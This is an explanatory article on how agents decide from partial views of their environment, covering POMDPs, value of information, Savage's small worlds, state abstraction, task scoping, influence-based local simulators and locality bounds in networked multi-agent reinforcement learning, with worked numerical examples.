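# When an Agent Can Decide from Part of the World's State

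## What it means to decide from a window

In the study of decision making, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a delivery robot, a computer program or a person planning a trip. Most agents can observe only a small part of their surroundings before they act. A warehouse robot senses only the aisle it is in, and a language model working on a large software project reads only some of the files. Control engineers, economists and computer scientists have studied when an agent can decide as well from a partial view as from a complete one, and what it loses when it can't.

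The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. A state describes everything in the environment that can affect what happens next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the environment got there. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent can distinguish. Its value is the average total reward it earns, with rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step into the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later carries about a third of the weight of an immediate one.

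In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment works the same way, but the agent does not see the state. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, which depends on the state but may not reveal it. The traditional approach, described in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024), is to compress everything the agent has seen and done into a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state. Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.3 to a door being closed, and its sensor, which is right nine times in ten, reads "closed". Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. An agent can choose actions as well from a correct belief as from the full history.

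A window is the part of the state, or of the past, that the agent uses when it decides. It may be a patch of nearby cells or the last few camera frames. For windows over time, *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) has a compact definition: a full-history policy picks its action from everything since the start, and an m-step policy picks it from the last m steps alone. The price of a window is its value loss:

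value loss = (value of the best policy using the full state) − (value of the best policy using the window)

This difference is never negative, because an agent with the full state can always ignore part of it. When the agent could never observe the full state anyway, theorists often compare the window with the full history instead. That standard is less demanding because even the full history can leave out parts of the state, such as a door that a robot has never passed.

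Truncation means deciding as if everything outside the window were absent, fixed or average, which an agent with a window need not do. A robot that cannot see a door may still allow for the chance that it is closed, whereas a truncating robot may plan as though the doorway were always clear.

A place, an event or an instruction can lie outside the window, and the agent can find out about some of these more easily than others. A robot that has not seen a distant door will see it on arrival, perhaps after a long walk. A past event may have left a trace, but a door that locks after its third use looks the same after the first use as after the second. Instructions often leave no trace. If the owner said in the morning to keep out of the east corridor, a robot that no longer has the message cannot learn this by inspecting the corridor. A standing rule like this, which stays in force for the whole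 task, belongs in the full description because it determines which actions count as good. A language-model agent can lose such a rule through compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter summary.

### Why agents leave things out

A robot moves on a floor of 20 by 20 cells with 20 doors, each open or closed. The robot can be in 400 positions and the doors in 2^20 combinations, so there are about 420 million states. If the robot tracks only its position and the two nearest doors, it has 400 × 4 = 1,600 situations to plan for. Each situation groups 262,144 full states that differ only in the other 18 doors. Adding another door to the floor doubles the number of states but leaves the number of situations at 1,600.

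Uncertainty makes the full problem even larger. A belief about this floor is a list of 420 million probabilities, which the robot would have to revise at every step. Sinha and Mahajan point out that keeping a belief also requires an accurate model of how the environment behaves, which an agent still learning about its surroundings does not have. Histories are no easier to use, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. A robot with four moves and five possible sensor readings has 20 combinations per step, so there are 8,000 possible three-step windows but about 10 trillion possible ten-step histories.

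*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews how hard planning can be. Even with a complete model, computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Approximating the best achievable value to within a fixed error is also PSPACE-hard. These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier. But using a short window doesn't solve the problem in general. Policies that use only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and finding the best of them is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

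### A door beyond the window

Deciding from a window can make a robot's trip longer. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a long route of 20 steps or a short one of 12. The short route has a door outside the robot's window, which is closed with probability p. If the robot reaches the door and finds it closed, it has to turn back, and the whole trip takes 40 steps.

If the robot can't see the door, the short route takes 12(1 − p) + 40p = 12 + 28p steps on average, and the long route takes 20. The robot's best choice is the route with the lower average, which takes min(12 + 28p, 20) steps. If it can see the door, it takes the short route when the door is open and the long one otherwise, which averages 12(1 − p) + 20p = 12 + 8p steps. The value loss is the difference between these two averages, min(20p, 8 − 8p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest at p = 2/7, where the short and long routes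 both average 20 steps and the loss is 40/7, or about 5.7 steps.

| Chance the door is closed | Best average without a view | Average with a view | Value loss | Loss if the robot assumes the door is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/7 | 20 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The last column shows the loss for a robot that truncates, planning as if the door were always open. At p = 0.9 it loses 18 steps. The limited window accounts for 0.8 of them, and the false assumption about what lies outside it accounts for the other 17.2. A poor result from an agent with a narrow view is therefore not by itself evidence that the view was too narrow, because the agent may have seen enough to decide well but made a bad guess about the rest.

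Omitted information matters only if it could change the choice. Stanford University's *Value-of-Information* puts the rule this way: "There is no value-of-information if you will not change your decision." At p = 0.9 the robot takes the long route, but a look at the door would change that choice one time in ten. Decision analysts call the worth of such a look the value of information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two common measures of it, the rise in expected utility and the most one should pay to learn the answer before choosing. Here, with everything counted in steps, the two measures are equal, and at p = 2/7 the robot should accept a detour of up to five steps to see the door.

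In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) worked out a less tidy case. A shopper thinks that some grapes are poor, fair or excellent with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and can buy up to three pounds. Without further information, the best choice is one pound, which has an expected utility of 1 unit. Tasting a few grapes first gives one of five impressions, from bad to good, and raises the expected utility to about 1.26 units. In Savage's tables, the second and third impressions, which together come up 46% of the time, leave the purchase at one pound and add nothing to the gain. The best impression has a chance of only 16%, but it moves the purchase to three pounds and supplies about three quarters of the gain, so a fact can be worth having even if it is irrelevant on most occasions.

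Savage also showed that a free observation never lowers the value of a decision problem, since the person can ignore it. He acknowledged apparent exceptions, such as a patient who would be miserable on learning of a fatal illness, and suggested that such information is not really free. Observations are also not free for a robot that needs time and computation to process them.

### Two meanings of "safe"

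All the losses in the table are averages. At p = 0.1, a robot that can't see the door does best by taking the short route, averaging only two steps more than a robot that can see it. But one trip in ten takes 40 steps, which would strand a robot whose battery lasts for only 30. The long route never strands the robot, but takes 5.2 more steps on average than the short one.

Whether the short route is "safe" therefore depends on what the word means. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several notions of safety, including a limit on average cost and a requirement that the system never leave a set of safe states. *SteinGate* (2026), a paper on learning methods that take account of rare bad outcomes, warns that a policy can meet a limit on expected cost by balancing a few catastrophic failures against many harmless runs. A requirement never to leave the safe states forbids this trade. *Sampling-Based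 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own limit on expected cost does not cap the cost of every run. Its main safety theorem holds "with high probability", where the probability concerns whether learning goes well. If it does, the theorem guarantees a limit only on average cost.

A window can show enough for good average performance but too little for a worst-case guarantee. The average loss shrinks as the closed door becomes rarer, and at p = 0.001 it is a fiftieth of a step. The guarantee doesn't depend on how small p is. As long as the door might be closed, the robot must either find out or take the long route. A limit on the probability of failure falls between these two standards. For example, a limit of 1% would allow the short route up to p = 0.01.

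### Small worlds and the frame problem

In the door example, someone has already decided that the door is what matters. Savage discussed this earlier decision using the term "small worlds". Under the principle "look before you leap", a person would choose one plan for their whole life, covering every state the world might be in. He called this "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on human beings, who cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. Instead, they consider a smaller world, ignoring some distinctions between states. If only the brown egg in a dozen matters, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the small world and covers 2^11 states of the larger one, much as each of the robot's 1,600 situations covers 262,144 states of the floor. Savage could not give general criteria for choosing small worlds and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

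Savage did find a way the choice can go wrong unnoticed. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and an ice cream is worth 3 units on a hot day and 1 on a cold day. Someone who treats "an ice cream" as a single fixed prize in their small world will value a ticket that pays out in hot weather three times as highly as one that pays out in cold. These choices are consistent, but they imply a 75% chance of a hot day when the true chance is 50%. Savage called a small world with this flaw a pseudo-microcosm. Ruling the flaw out requires checking that the difference in worth between the prizes does not depend on which event occurs, and he conceded that this seemed impossible without "taking the grand world much too seriously". He thought the danger remote, but it means that consistent choices inside a window don't prove the window is wide enough.

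Later writers doubted that people neglect distinctions on purpose. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, describes a decision-maker who is unaware of the missing distinctions but suspects that some are missing. His position is harder than the robot's, because the robot knew that there was a door and how often it was closed. For Savage, spelling out more of what a model leaves implicit could not change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls such changes of choice "a fact of life" and recommends enlarging the small world as deliberation goes on. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage's theory presupposes a person who has examined every possible piece of news in advance. Where the world is too large for that, as in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, a surprise can be a good reason to rethink the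 whole model, not just update its probabilities.

Artificial intelligence researchers met the same difficulty when they used logic to describe actions. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem, which is how a program can represent what an action changes without also listing everything it doesn't change. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a program with 50 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 50,000 statements like "painting an object does not move it". Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem, with rules that let a program assume nothing changes unless it has evidence otherwise.

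Philosophers took up the wider question of how an agent can tell what is relevant. Suppose a robot lifts a cup out of a cupboard, updates the cup's position and leaves its other records unchanged. This is "fixed" truncation, and it usually works, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot now has the spoon in the wrong place. A rule for what to check would help, but relevance depends on the task. The newly bare shelf matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, but not if it is making tea. A rule for recognising the task would need its own account of which features matter, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw this as an endless regress. The regress is less of a problem in narrow domains, where the designer knows every potentially relevant fact beforehand. On the floor with 20 doors, for example, one can prove which doors a robot may ignore.

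## Proofs that some parts of the state can be left out at no cost

If one of the 20 doors on the robot's floor leads only to a cupboard, and the robot never needs anything inside, it can plan just as well without knowing whether that door is open. Proving this means showing that the door affects neither the rewards nor anything that later affects them. Researchers have found ways to prove the same for single observations, groups of states, variables in a planning problem and everything outside a local region.

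### Observations that add nothing

An influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) draws uncertain quantities as ovals, decisions as rectangles and the values the agent cares about as diamonds. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides, and the other arrows show what directly depends on what. Sometimes we can tell from the arrows, without knowing any probabilities, that an observation is worthless.

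*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a test for whether an agent can ignore an observation. An observation X is "nonrequisite" for a decision D if, given D and everything else the agent observes before making it, X is independent of all the rewards that D can affect. Each action then has the same expected total of those rewards whatever X turns out to be, so X can't change which action is best, and the agent can ignore it without losing expected reward.

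Suppose a caretaker's timetable determines when a door is open. If a robot has a live camera on the door, and the door will stay as it is until the robot gets there, the timetable adds nothing to what the robot knows about the trip. But if the robot has only a sensor that is right nine times in ten, the timetable is still useful because it can correct a wrong reading. Whether an agent can do without an observation depends on what else it observes. In one diagram in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, the agent knows five variables before its third decision and needs only one of them.

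An analyst has to repeat the test, because removing one observation can make another useless. Suppose an indoor robot hears a weather forecast before choosing its morning route and a weather report before choosing its afternoon speed. The weather affects neither job. At first the forecast seems to matter in the morning because it predicts the report, which the robot might use to choose its speed. Once the analyst removes the report from the afternoon decision, the forecast has no path to the rewards and can be removed too.

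Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that it never removes an observation the agent needs. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* adds that no test based on the graph alone can remove more. For any observation the procedure keeps, some set of probabilities and rewards fits the graph and makes the observation valuable, though the actual problem may have different ones. The procedure would keep an observation of a door on the robot's route even if the door is never closed, because the graph shows that the door affects the trip but not how often it is closed. Following Shachter, an analyst can also test a sensor that the agent doesn't have yet by drawing the missing arrow and checking whether the procedure keeps it.

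The completeness result covers uncertain quantities but not the agent's own earlier decisions. The test may require an agent to remember an earlier decision, even though the agent could do without the memory by always making that decision in the same optimal way. The result also requires a "soluble" graph, in which the agent remembers the past observations that matter. An agent that keeps only a short window of the past may not meet this condition. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, studied a proposed test for such cases. They proved that some of its conditions are necessary but did not settle whether the others are, so the test might still keep observations that a better one could remove.

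### States that the agent can treat as one

A designer can merge states into groups instead of dropping observations, and let the agent plan for each group. What this preserves depends on how much the merged states have in common.

The strictest rule, called bisimulation, merges two states only if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving into each group. Two states that differ only in whether the cupboard door is open meet this rule, even if the door swings open and shut on its own. Merging them loses nothing, which can be shown by working backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, merged states have the same value because they give the same rewards. With two steps left, they give the same rewards now and lead to each group with the same probability. Since all the states in a group have the same value with one step left, the merged states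 also have the same value with two. The argument extends to any number of steps. A policy that treats merged states alike therefore has the same value in the small model as in the full one, and the best such policy is optimal.

A much looser rule merges states whenever they have the same best action. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left and reach corridor A in two steps, or turn right and reach corridor B in one. In both corridors the best action is to go forward, but the goal is 5 steps away in A and 15 in B. If the designer merges the corridors, the agent can still follow the best policy, which is to go left and then forward and takes 7 steps. But a planner that has only the merged model can't find this policy, because in that model both turns lead to the same corridor and the right turn gets there sooner. The planner therefore chooses the right turn, and the trip takes 16 steps.

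An intermediate rule merges states if each action has the same long-run value in all of them, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Planning with the merged model produces an optimal policy, although the model may give the wrong values for suboptimal policies.

| What the merged states agree on | Can the agent still follow an optimal policy? | Does planning with the merged model find one? | Does the model give the right value for every policy on the groups? |
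|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run value of each action | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Best action only | Yes | Not always | Not always |

The looser rules allow larger groups, but checking them directly requires the best actions or their values, which the planner was supposed to work out. Bisimulation needs only the rewards and transition probabilities, but it applies less often. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, point out that methods for merging states can guarantee a small loss only if the merged states have similar transition probabilities. They typically don't when a designer wants to leave out whole variables. For example, leaving out whether a door on the robot's route is open would merge states where the robot can get through with states where it can't.

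### Working back from the goal

Some variables matter for one task and not for another. Kumar, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Task Scoping*, developed a way to find the variables and actions that cannot matter for a particular goal and starting state. Their method applies to planning problems without chance events, in which the planner knows the conditions and effects of every action. It works as follows:

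1. Mark as relevant the variables in the goal that do not yet have the right values.
2. Keep only the actions that change a relevant variable. Merge actions that change the relevant variables in the same way, and note their side effects on other variables.
3. Check each condition that the goal and these actions depend on. If it is true at the start and none of the kept actions touches it, treat it as permanently true. Otherwise, mark its variables as relevant.
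4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark.

In the paper's running example, an agent in a playroom has to frighten a monkey by throwing a ball at a bell. It can do this only while music is playing and when its eye, hand and marker are in the right places, so their positions are relevant. If the music is already on, none of the necessary movements turns it off, so the method treats "music on" as permanently true and leaves out the lights, which the agent would need only to start the music. If the room is silent at the start, the music becomes relevant, and so do the lights, because the button that starts the music works only when they are on. The thermostat is irrelevant in both cases. The agent's hand may flick it while moving north, but this doesn't change where the hand ends up, and no action depends on the temperature.

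Kumar and colleagues proved that the reduced problem keeps an optimal plan. Their proof starts with any plan for the full problem and replaces every action that changes no relevant variable with doing nothing. The remaining actions don't affect the permanently true conditions, so those conditions stay true, each remaining action still works, and the plan reaches the goal at no greater cost. Conversely, any plan for the reduced problem also works in the full one. The proof assumes that only the agent's actions change the conditions it relies on. If a child could turn off the music, the plan might fail, and the agent couldn't foresee this from the reduced model because it leaves out the music.

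Scoping is usually quick because it examines variables and action rules without listing states. Its running time grows roughly with the number of variables times the number of rules. The table gives some measured times in seconds.

| Task | Planning alone | Scoping and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft: dye wool | 168 | 5.14 |
| Minecraft: craft planks | 16.0 | 8.18 |
| Minecraft: make a bed | 3,450 | 212 |
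| Playroom, largest version | 38.7 | 8.53 |
| Satellite, problem 7 | 689 | 105 |
| DriverLog, problem 15 | 10.6 | 13.4 |
| Gripper, problem 4 | 1.45 | 1.69 |

The Minecraft tasks use a simplified version of the video game with about 10^135 states. For the wool task, scoping left about 10^25 states and made planning more than 30 times faster. As the researchers added irrelevant switches and buttons to the playroom, planning without scoping went from 8 to 39 seconds, while planning after scoping stayed at about 7 seconds.

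The gains depend on how much there is to remove. Satellite, DriverLog and Gripper come from an international planning competition whose problems generally contain little irrelevant material, so Kumar and colleagues added some to Satellite and DriverLog. They left Gripper unchanged, and scoping found nothing to remove from it. Scoping shrank the DriverLog problem but took more time than it saved. The large speed-ups are evidence about agents whose models cover far more than the task at hand, such as a household robot that knows how to do many jobs.

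### Replacing the outside with a prediction

Task scoping has to keep any variable that the plan may depend on. Traffic across a city, for example, affects how many cars arrive at a junction, so a controller for the junction's lights can't treat it as irrelevant. But distant traffic affects the junction only through the roads leading into it. Influence-based abstraction uses such bottlenecks.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) divides the variables into a local region and an outside. The region must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations and rewards. Influence sources are the outside variables, or other agents' actions, that directly affect the region. If the agent knew the values of these sources, no other fact about the outside would help it predict the next local state.

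The agent usually doesn't know these values, but it can predict them from what has happened locally. Let x be the local state, x′ the next local state, a the action, u the values of the sources, and d the part of the local history that helps to predict them. Then:

P(x′ | x, d, a) = Σ_u P(x′ | x, u, a) · I(u | d)

The function I, called the influence, gives the probability of each value of the sources. It depends on history because local events carry information about the outside. For example, if no car has come from the north for several minutes, the road there may be blocked.

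In one example, a rover crosses a planet while a satellite decides whether to send it a route plan. The satellite's decision may depend on its battery and everything it has observed. The rover needs only the probability that a plan will arrive at the next step. The only part of its own history that helps predict this is whether and when a plan has already arrived.

Oliehoek and colleagues proved that, if the other agents' policies are fixed, planning with the local model is as good as planning with a full model, in which the agent keeps a belief about the whole environment, including what the other agents have seen and done. This belief is the probability of the local state and d, multiplied by the probability of everything outside the region given those. By the definition of d, the rest of the local history doesn't help predict the sources once d is known. Summing over the outside therefore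 leaves only I(u | d), and both models give the same probabilities for what happens next in the region. Rewards and observations are also the same in both models, because they depend directly only on local variables.

The proof then works backwards in time, like the argument for bisimulation. At the last step, the value of a situation is the best expected reward, which is the same in both models. One step earlier, the value combines an expected reward with the values of the situations that may follow, and these are also the same in both models. Repeating this step back to the start shows that the two models have the same optimal value.

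The standard of comparison is an agent with the same observations and a complete model, not one that sees the full state. Under the theorem, the agent can stop modelling the outside, but it can't ignore any of its observations. Oliehoek and colleagues note that leaving out observations would in general reduce the achievable value.

### The price of an exact prediction

Suppose the rover has 100 possible locations, and the satellite has 10 battery levels and 10 possible observations. By step 5, the full model has 2 × 100 × 10 × 20^5 states, or 6.4 billion, because it includes everything the satellite may have seen and done. The local model has only 700 states, 100 locations times 7 possibilities for whether and when the plan arrived. But computing how likely the satellite is to send a plan still requires tracking 10 × 20^5, or 32 million, combinations of its battery level and history. This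 number grows exponentially with time, although it is no longer multiplied by the number of rover locations.

The local model can even be larger than the full one. In another example, two robots search a house for a lost object. To predict its partner's position, a robot may need the whole history of its own position, the object's position and whether either robot has found the object. With 20 rooms, the local model at step 2 has 512 million states and the full model has 410 million. If the object stays put and the robots move predictably from known starting points, the local model shrinks to 1,280 states and the full one to about a million.

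In general, the number of possible local histories grows exponentially with time, and each may require a separate hard calculation about the outside. Computing the influence exactly can therefore be as hard as solving the original problem. It is worthwhile when the problem has a convenient structure, or when the agent can reuse the same influence many times, for example when its local task changes but the outside does not.

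### What an approximate prediction costs

Most practical work replaces the exact influence I with an approximation Î, usually a neural network. Congeduti and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting loss, compared with using the exact influence:

loss ≤ 2h² · R · max_{t,d} Σ_u |I(u | d) − Î(u | d)|

Here h is the number of steps in the task, R is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and the maximum is taken over every time t and every local history d. Suppose a task has 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and the predictor's largest error is to put the chance of a car arriving at 50.5% when it is really 50%. Then the sum is 0.01 and the loss is at most 2. If the prediction is 55% instead, the sum is 0.1 and the limit on the loss is 20. Total reward must lie between −10 and 10, so the loss could not exceed 20 even without this limit.

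The bound depends on the worst error for any history, however rare. Designers usually train neural networks by minimising cross-entropy, which reduces the average error. Congeduti and colleagues used a second bound, based on the same measure of error, to show that this is broadly the right objective. However, the error on a rare history can be large even when the average is low. Both bounds also require the exact influence, which the designer was trying to avoid computing. A third version uses samples instead, but needs many for every possible history. For a more practical guide, the researchers measured the average error on test data in a rover task, a traffic network with four junctions and a firefighting problem. In all three, the agent's policy improved as the average error fell.

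An imperfect prediction may also lead to an optimal policy. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) proved that two predictions lead to the same optimal policy if this gap is always more than twice the largest difference the predictions make to an action's value. With 10 steps left and rewards of at most 1, a difference of 0.01 between the predictions changes an action's value by at most 0.55, so a gap of more than 1.1 is enough.

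This result matters when many agents learn at once. Each time an agent changes its policy, it may change its influence on its neighbours and make their predictions out of date. If the action gaps are large enough, the neighbours can keep using the old predictions for a while without choosing worse actions. Suau and colleagues trained large systems of agents in a few hours by retraining the predictors only occasionally and running the local regions in parallel.

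### Tests of local simulators

A local simulator models only the agent's region and uses a trained predictor to supply the influence sources. He, Suau and Oliehoek (2020), in *Influence-Augmented Online Planning for Complex Environments*, tested one in a game where agents sit in a circle and each tries to grab the chair on its left or right. An agent gets the chair only if its neighbour doesn't try for the same one. In games with 5 to 129 agents, a planner that ran 1,000 simulations per move earned about as much reward with the local simulator as with the full one. As the number of agents grew, the time per move barely increased with the local simulator but rose quickly with the full one. With only a few agents the local simulator was slower, because running the neural network took longer than simulating everyone. A version that guessed the neighbours' moves at random earned significantly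 less, which shows that simulating a smaller world was not enough without the trained predictor.

He and colleagues also gave a traffic-light controller in a network of nine junctions a fixed time for each decision. The local simulator completed more than twice as many simulations in that time and led to better decisions when time was short, but its advantage shrank as the time limit rose. A less accurate model can therefore be the better choice for an agent that has to act quickly.

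Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, used the same idea to train agents by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. One agent controlled a junction in a network of 25, and another controlled a robot in a warehouse with 36. Both performed as well as agents trained on the full simulator and took about a third of the time to train. With an untrained predictor, the traffic agent did much worse, but the warehouse robot did reasonably well because it could still learn the basic strategy for collecting items. The predictor's accuracy seems to matter less when neighbours have less influence. In the chair game, the local simulator came closer to the full one when He and colleagues changed the rules so that neighbours' choices had less effect on who got a chair.

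The agent's memory also limits how good the predictor needs to be. Suau and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an agent that uses only the last k steps loses nothing if the predictor also uses only those steps. They checked this in a warehouse where items disappeared after exactly eight steps. An agent without memory did no better with a predictor that had memory, but an agent with memory needed such a predictor. The theorem compares only policies with the same short memory, so it doesn't show that k steps are enough to decide well.

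Predictors can also fail when the agent's behaviour changes, because a network trained on data from one policy may learn patterns that hold only under that policy. Suau and colleagues therefore recommend giving the network only the variables needed to predict the sources, and in the traffic test they withheld the state of the lights for this reason.

### The model needed to prove irrelevance

Proving that a robot can ignore the cupboard door requires knowing where the door leads. The graph test needs every arrow that could connect an observation to a reward, including arrows between variables the agent will later ignore. Task scoping has to examine every action, and the local simulators were trained on data from a full simulator. The designer therefore still has to build a full model, even though the agent doesn't have to plan with it.

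This work can still be worthwhile, because the designer does it once and the agent saves time on every decision. The knowledge required can also be fairly coarse, since the graph test uses no probabilities and task scoping doesn't list the states. But a proof of irrelevance is only as reliable as the model it is based on. If the cupboard contains a switch for the corridor lights and a draught from the open door can trip it, a diagram without an arrow from the door to the switch will still support ignoring the door, and the robot might then mistake the dark corridor for a camera fault.

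He and colleagues warn that a learned predictor may fail on rare inputs, which could be catastrophic in critical systems, and they call for extensive testing before anyone relies on one. Such tests also require access to the outside or a good simulation of it. A designer without either may still know something less detailed, for example that effects weaken with distance.

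## Proofs that distant parts of a network matter less

Distant traffic matters to a traffic-light controller, but a designer may still be able to prove that ignoring it reduces performance only slightly. A jam ten junctions away has to spread from junction to junction, and by the time it arrives, its effect may have weakened or the discount factor may have reduced its weight. Such proofs give a bound on the error that shrinks as the window of observed junctions widens, so the designer can choose a window that gives the required accuracy.

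### One link per step

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies networks in which each node is an agent with its own state, action and reward. A node's next state depends on its own current state and action and on the current states of its direct neighbours. Its reward depends only on its own state and action, and it chooses its action based only on its own state. The nodes share one aim, to maximise the average discounted reward across the network.

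In one of their examples, an epidemic spreads between nodes. A healthy node's chance of infection depends on how many of its neighbours are infected and on its own control measures, such as its level of vaccination. A node earns a reward of 1 at each step while healthy, minus the cost of its measures. The same model fits road links that pass cars to one another and wireless users who compete for access points.

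The κ-hop neighbourhood of an agent is the part of the network within κ links of it. Suppose two copies of a network start out identical inside this neighbourhood but different outside it, and every node follows the same fixed policy in both. After one step, the difference can have reached nodes κ links from the agent. After two steps it can have reached nodes κ − 1 links away, and it can't reach the agent itself until step κ + 1. The agent's expected rewards are therefore the same in both copies up to step κ. If every reward lies between 0 and r̄, the expected rewards differ by at most r̄ at each later step, and discounting gives:

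difference in value ≤ r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + … = r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)

The argument uses only the map of the network and the discount factor. It holds however strongly neighbours affect one another, because it allows for the worst case, in which a distant change removes the agent's whole reward at every step after the change reaches it.

Qu and colleagues used the bound to justify truncated value functions, which estimate an agent's value using only the states and actions in its κ-hop neighbourhood. The designer can assume any fixed states for the rest of the network, or any weighted average of them, and the estimate's error will stay within the bound even if that assumption is wrong.

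### How wide the window has to be

Suppose the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, so values lie between 0 and 10, and the designer will accept an error of 0.1. The bound is then 10 × 0.9^(κ+1), which first falls below 0.1 at κ = 43. On a square grid where each cell has four neighbours, a κ-hop neighbourhood contains 2κ² + 2κ + 1 cells, which is 3,785 for κ = 43, compared with 87 on a line.

Many networks forget their starting condition faster than this. Suppose that after t steps, under any policy and from any start, the probabilities for the agent's state and action are within c′μ^t of their long-run values, where μ is below 1. Two copies with different starts then differ by at most 2c′μ^t, and adding up the discounted differences from step κ + 1 gives a second bound:

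difference in value ≤ 2c′r̄(γμ)^(κ+1)/(1 − γμ)

With c′ = 1 and μ = 0.5, a window of κ = 4, which covers 41 cells, is enough. The table shows the smallest window that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 for several discount factors.

| γ | General bound: κ | Cells on a grid | With fast mixing: κ | Cells on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 41 | 2 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 181 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 3,785 | 4 | 41 |
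| 0.99 | 687 | 945,313 | 5 | 61 |

The general bound is of little use when γ is close to 1. This is partly because values can then reach 100, which makes an error of 0.1 a stricter requirement, but even allowing an error of 1 would require κ = 458. If the network mixes quickly, the discount factor hardly matters, but the designer has to know that it mixes this quickly under every policy the agents might adopt.

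Even 41 cells can be too many for a table of values. If each cell has two states and two actions, the neighbourhood has 4^41 combinations of states and actions, or about 5 × 10^24. On a line, the neighbourhood for κ = 4 has nine nodes and 262,144 combinations. The reduction depends on the shape of the network as well as on κ. If every node is linked to every other, the neighbourhood for κ = 1 contains the whole network, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method then gives no reduction.

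A designer can also leave out variables inside the neighbourhood. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) start with the variables that directly affect an agent's reward, add the neighbouring variables that affect those, and continue outwards for κ links, much as task scoping works back from a goal. They prove an error bound twice as large as the original, or three times as large if the agents' policies also use fewer variables. At γ = 0.9, keeping the error within 0.1 would take κ = 50 or 54 instead of 43, but with fewer variables to track at each node. The agents learn from data which variables matter, and the guarantee for this step assumes that no influences cancel each other exactly and that each real influence is strong enough to detect.

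### When the choice stays the same

An error in an agent's estimates does no harm if the agent still chooses the same action. As with Suau and colleagues' predictions of outside influence, whether it does depends on the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the best action can look at most ε worse than it is and the second best at most ε better, so the agent still chooses the best action if the gap is more than 2ε.

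With an error limit ε of 0.1, the gap between two actions' values must be more than 0.2 to guarantee that the agent chooses the better one. If the actions are really worth 5.00 and 4.85, the agent might estimate them at 4.92 and 4.93 and choose the worse one, losing 0.15 in value. A single wrong choice loses at most 2ε if everyone follows the given policies afterwards.

The agent can apply this test without seeing the rest of the network. If its *estimated* gap is more than 2ε, the action that looks best is best, because errors of at most ε can't reverse the order. If the estimated gap is smaller, the agent can examine more of the network before it decides. The action that looked best may still be best, since ignoring the rest of the network often shifts the estimates for both actions in the same direction.

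So far the test covers only the agent's own reward. An agent that cares about the whole network must also consider how its action affects others, but this effect also spreads one link per step. Qu and colleagues therefore let each agent add up the estimated values of only the nodes within κ links.

### What agents can learn from a window

In Qu and colleagues' learning method, each agent estimates truncated values from experience in its κ-hop neighbourhood and uses them to decide how to adjust its policy. Agents share information only within this neighbourhood during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own state alone.

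They tested the method on a line of eight nodes with γ = 0.7, where only the node at the left end could earn a reward. The shortfall from the best possible result shrank roughly exponentially as κ rose to 4 and then stopped shrinking, which they attribute to harder training and noise. The result agrees with the theory, but the best policy in this example is for every node to always take the same action, so the test can't show how well local policies do when the best action depends on something far away.

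The method's guarantee is also limited. Qu and colleagues proved that learning gets close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policies would bring any noticeable improvement. A stationary point may be far from the best policy, or even from the best local one. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives two small examples of what can go wrong.

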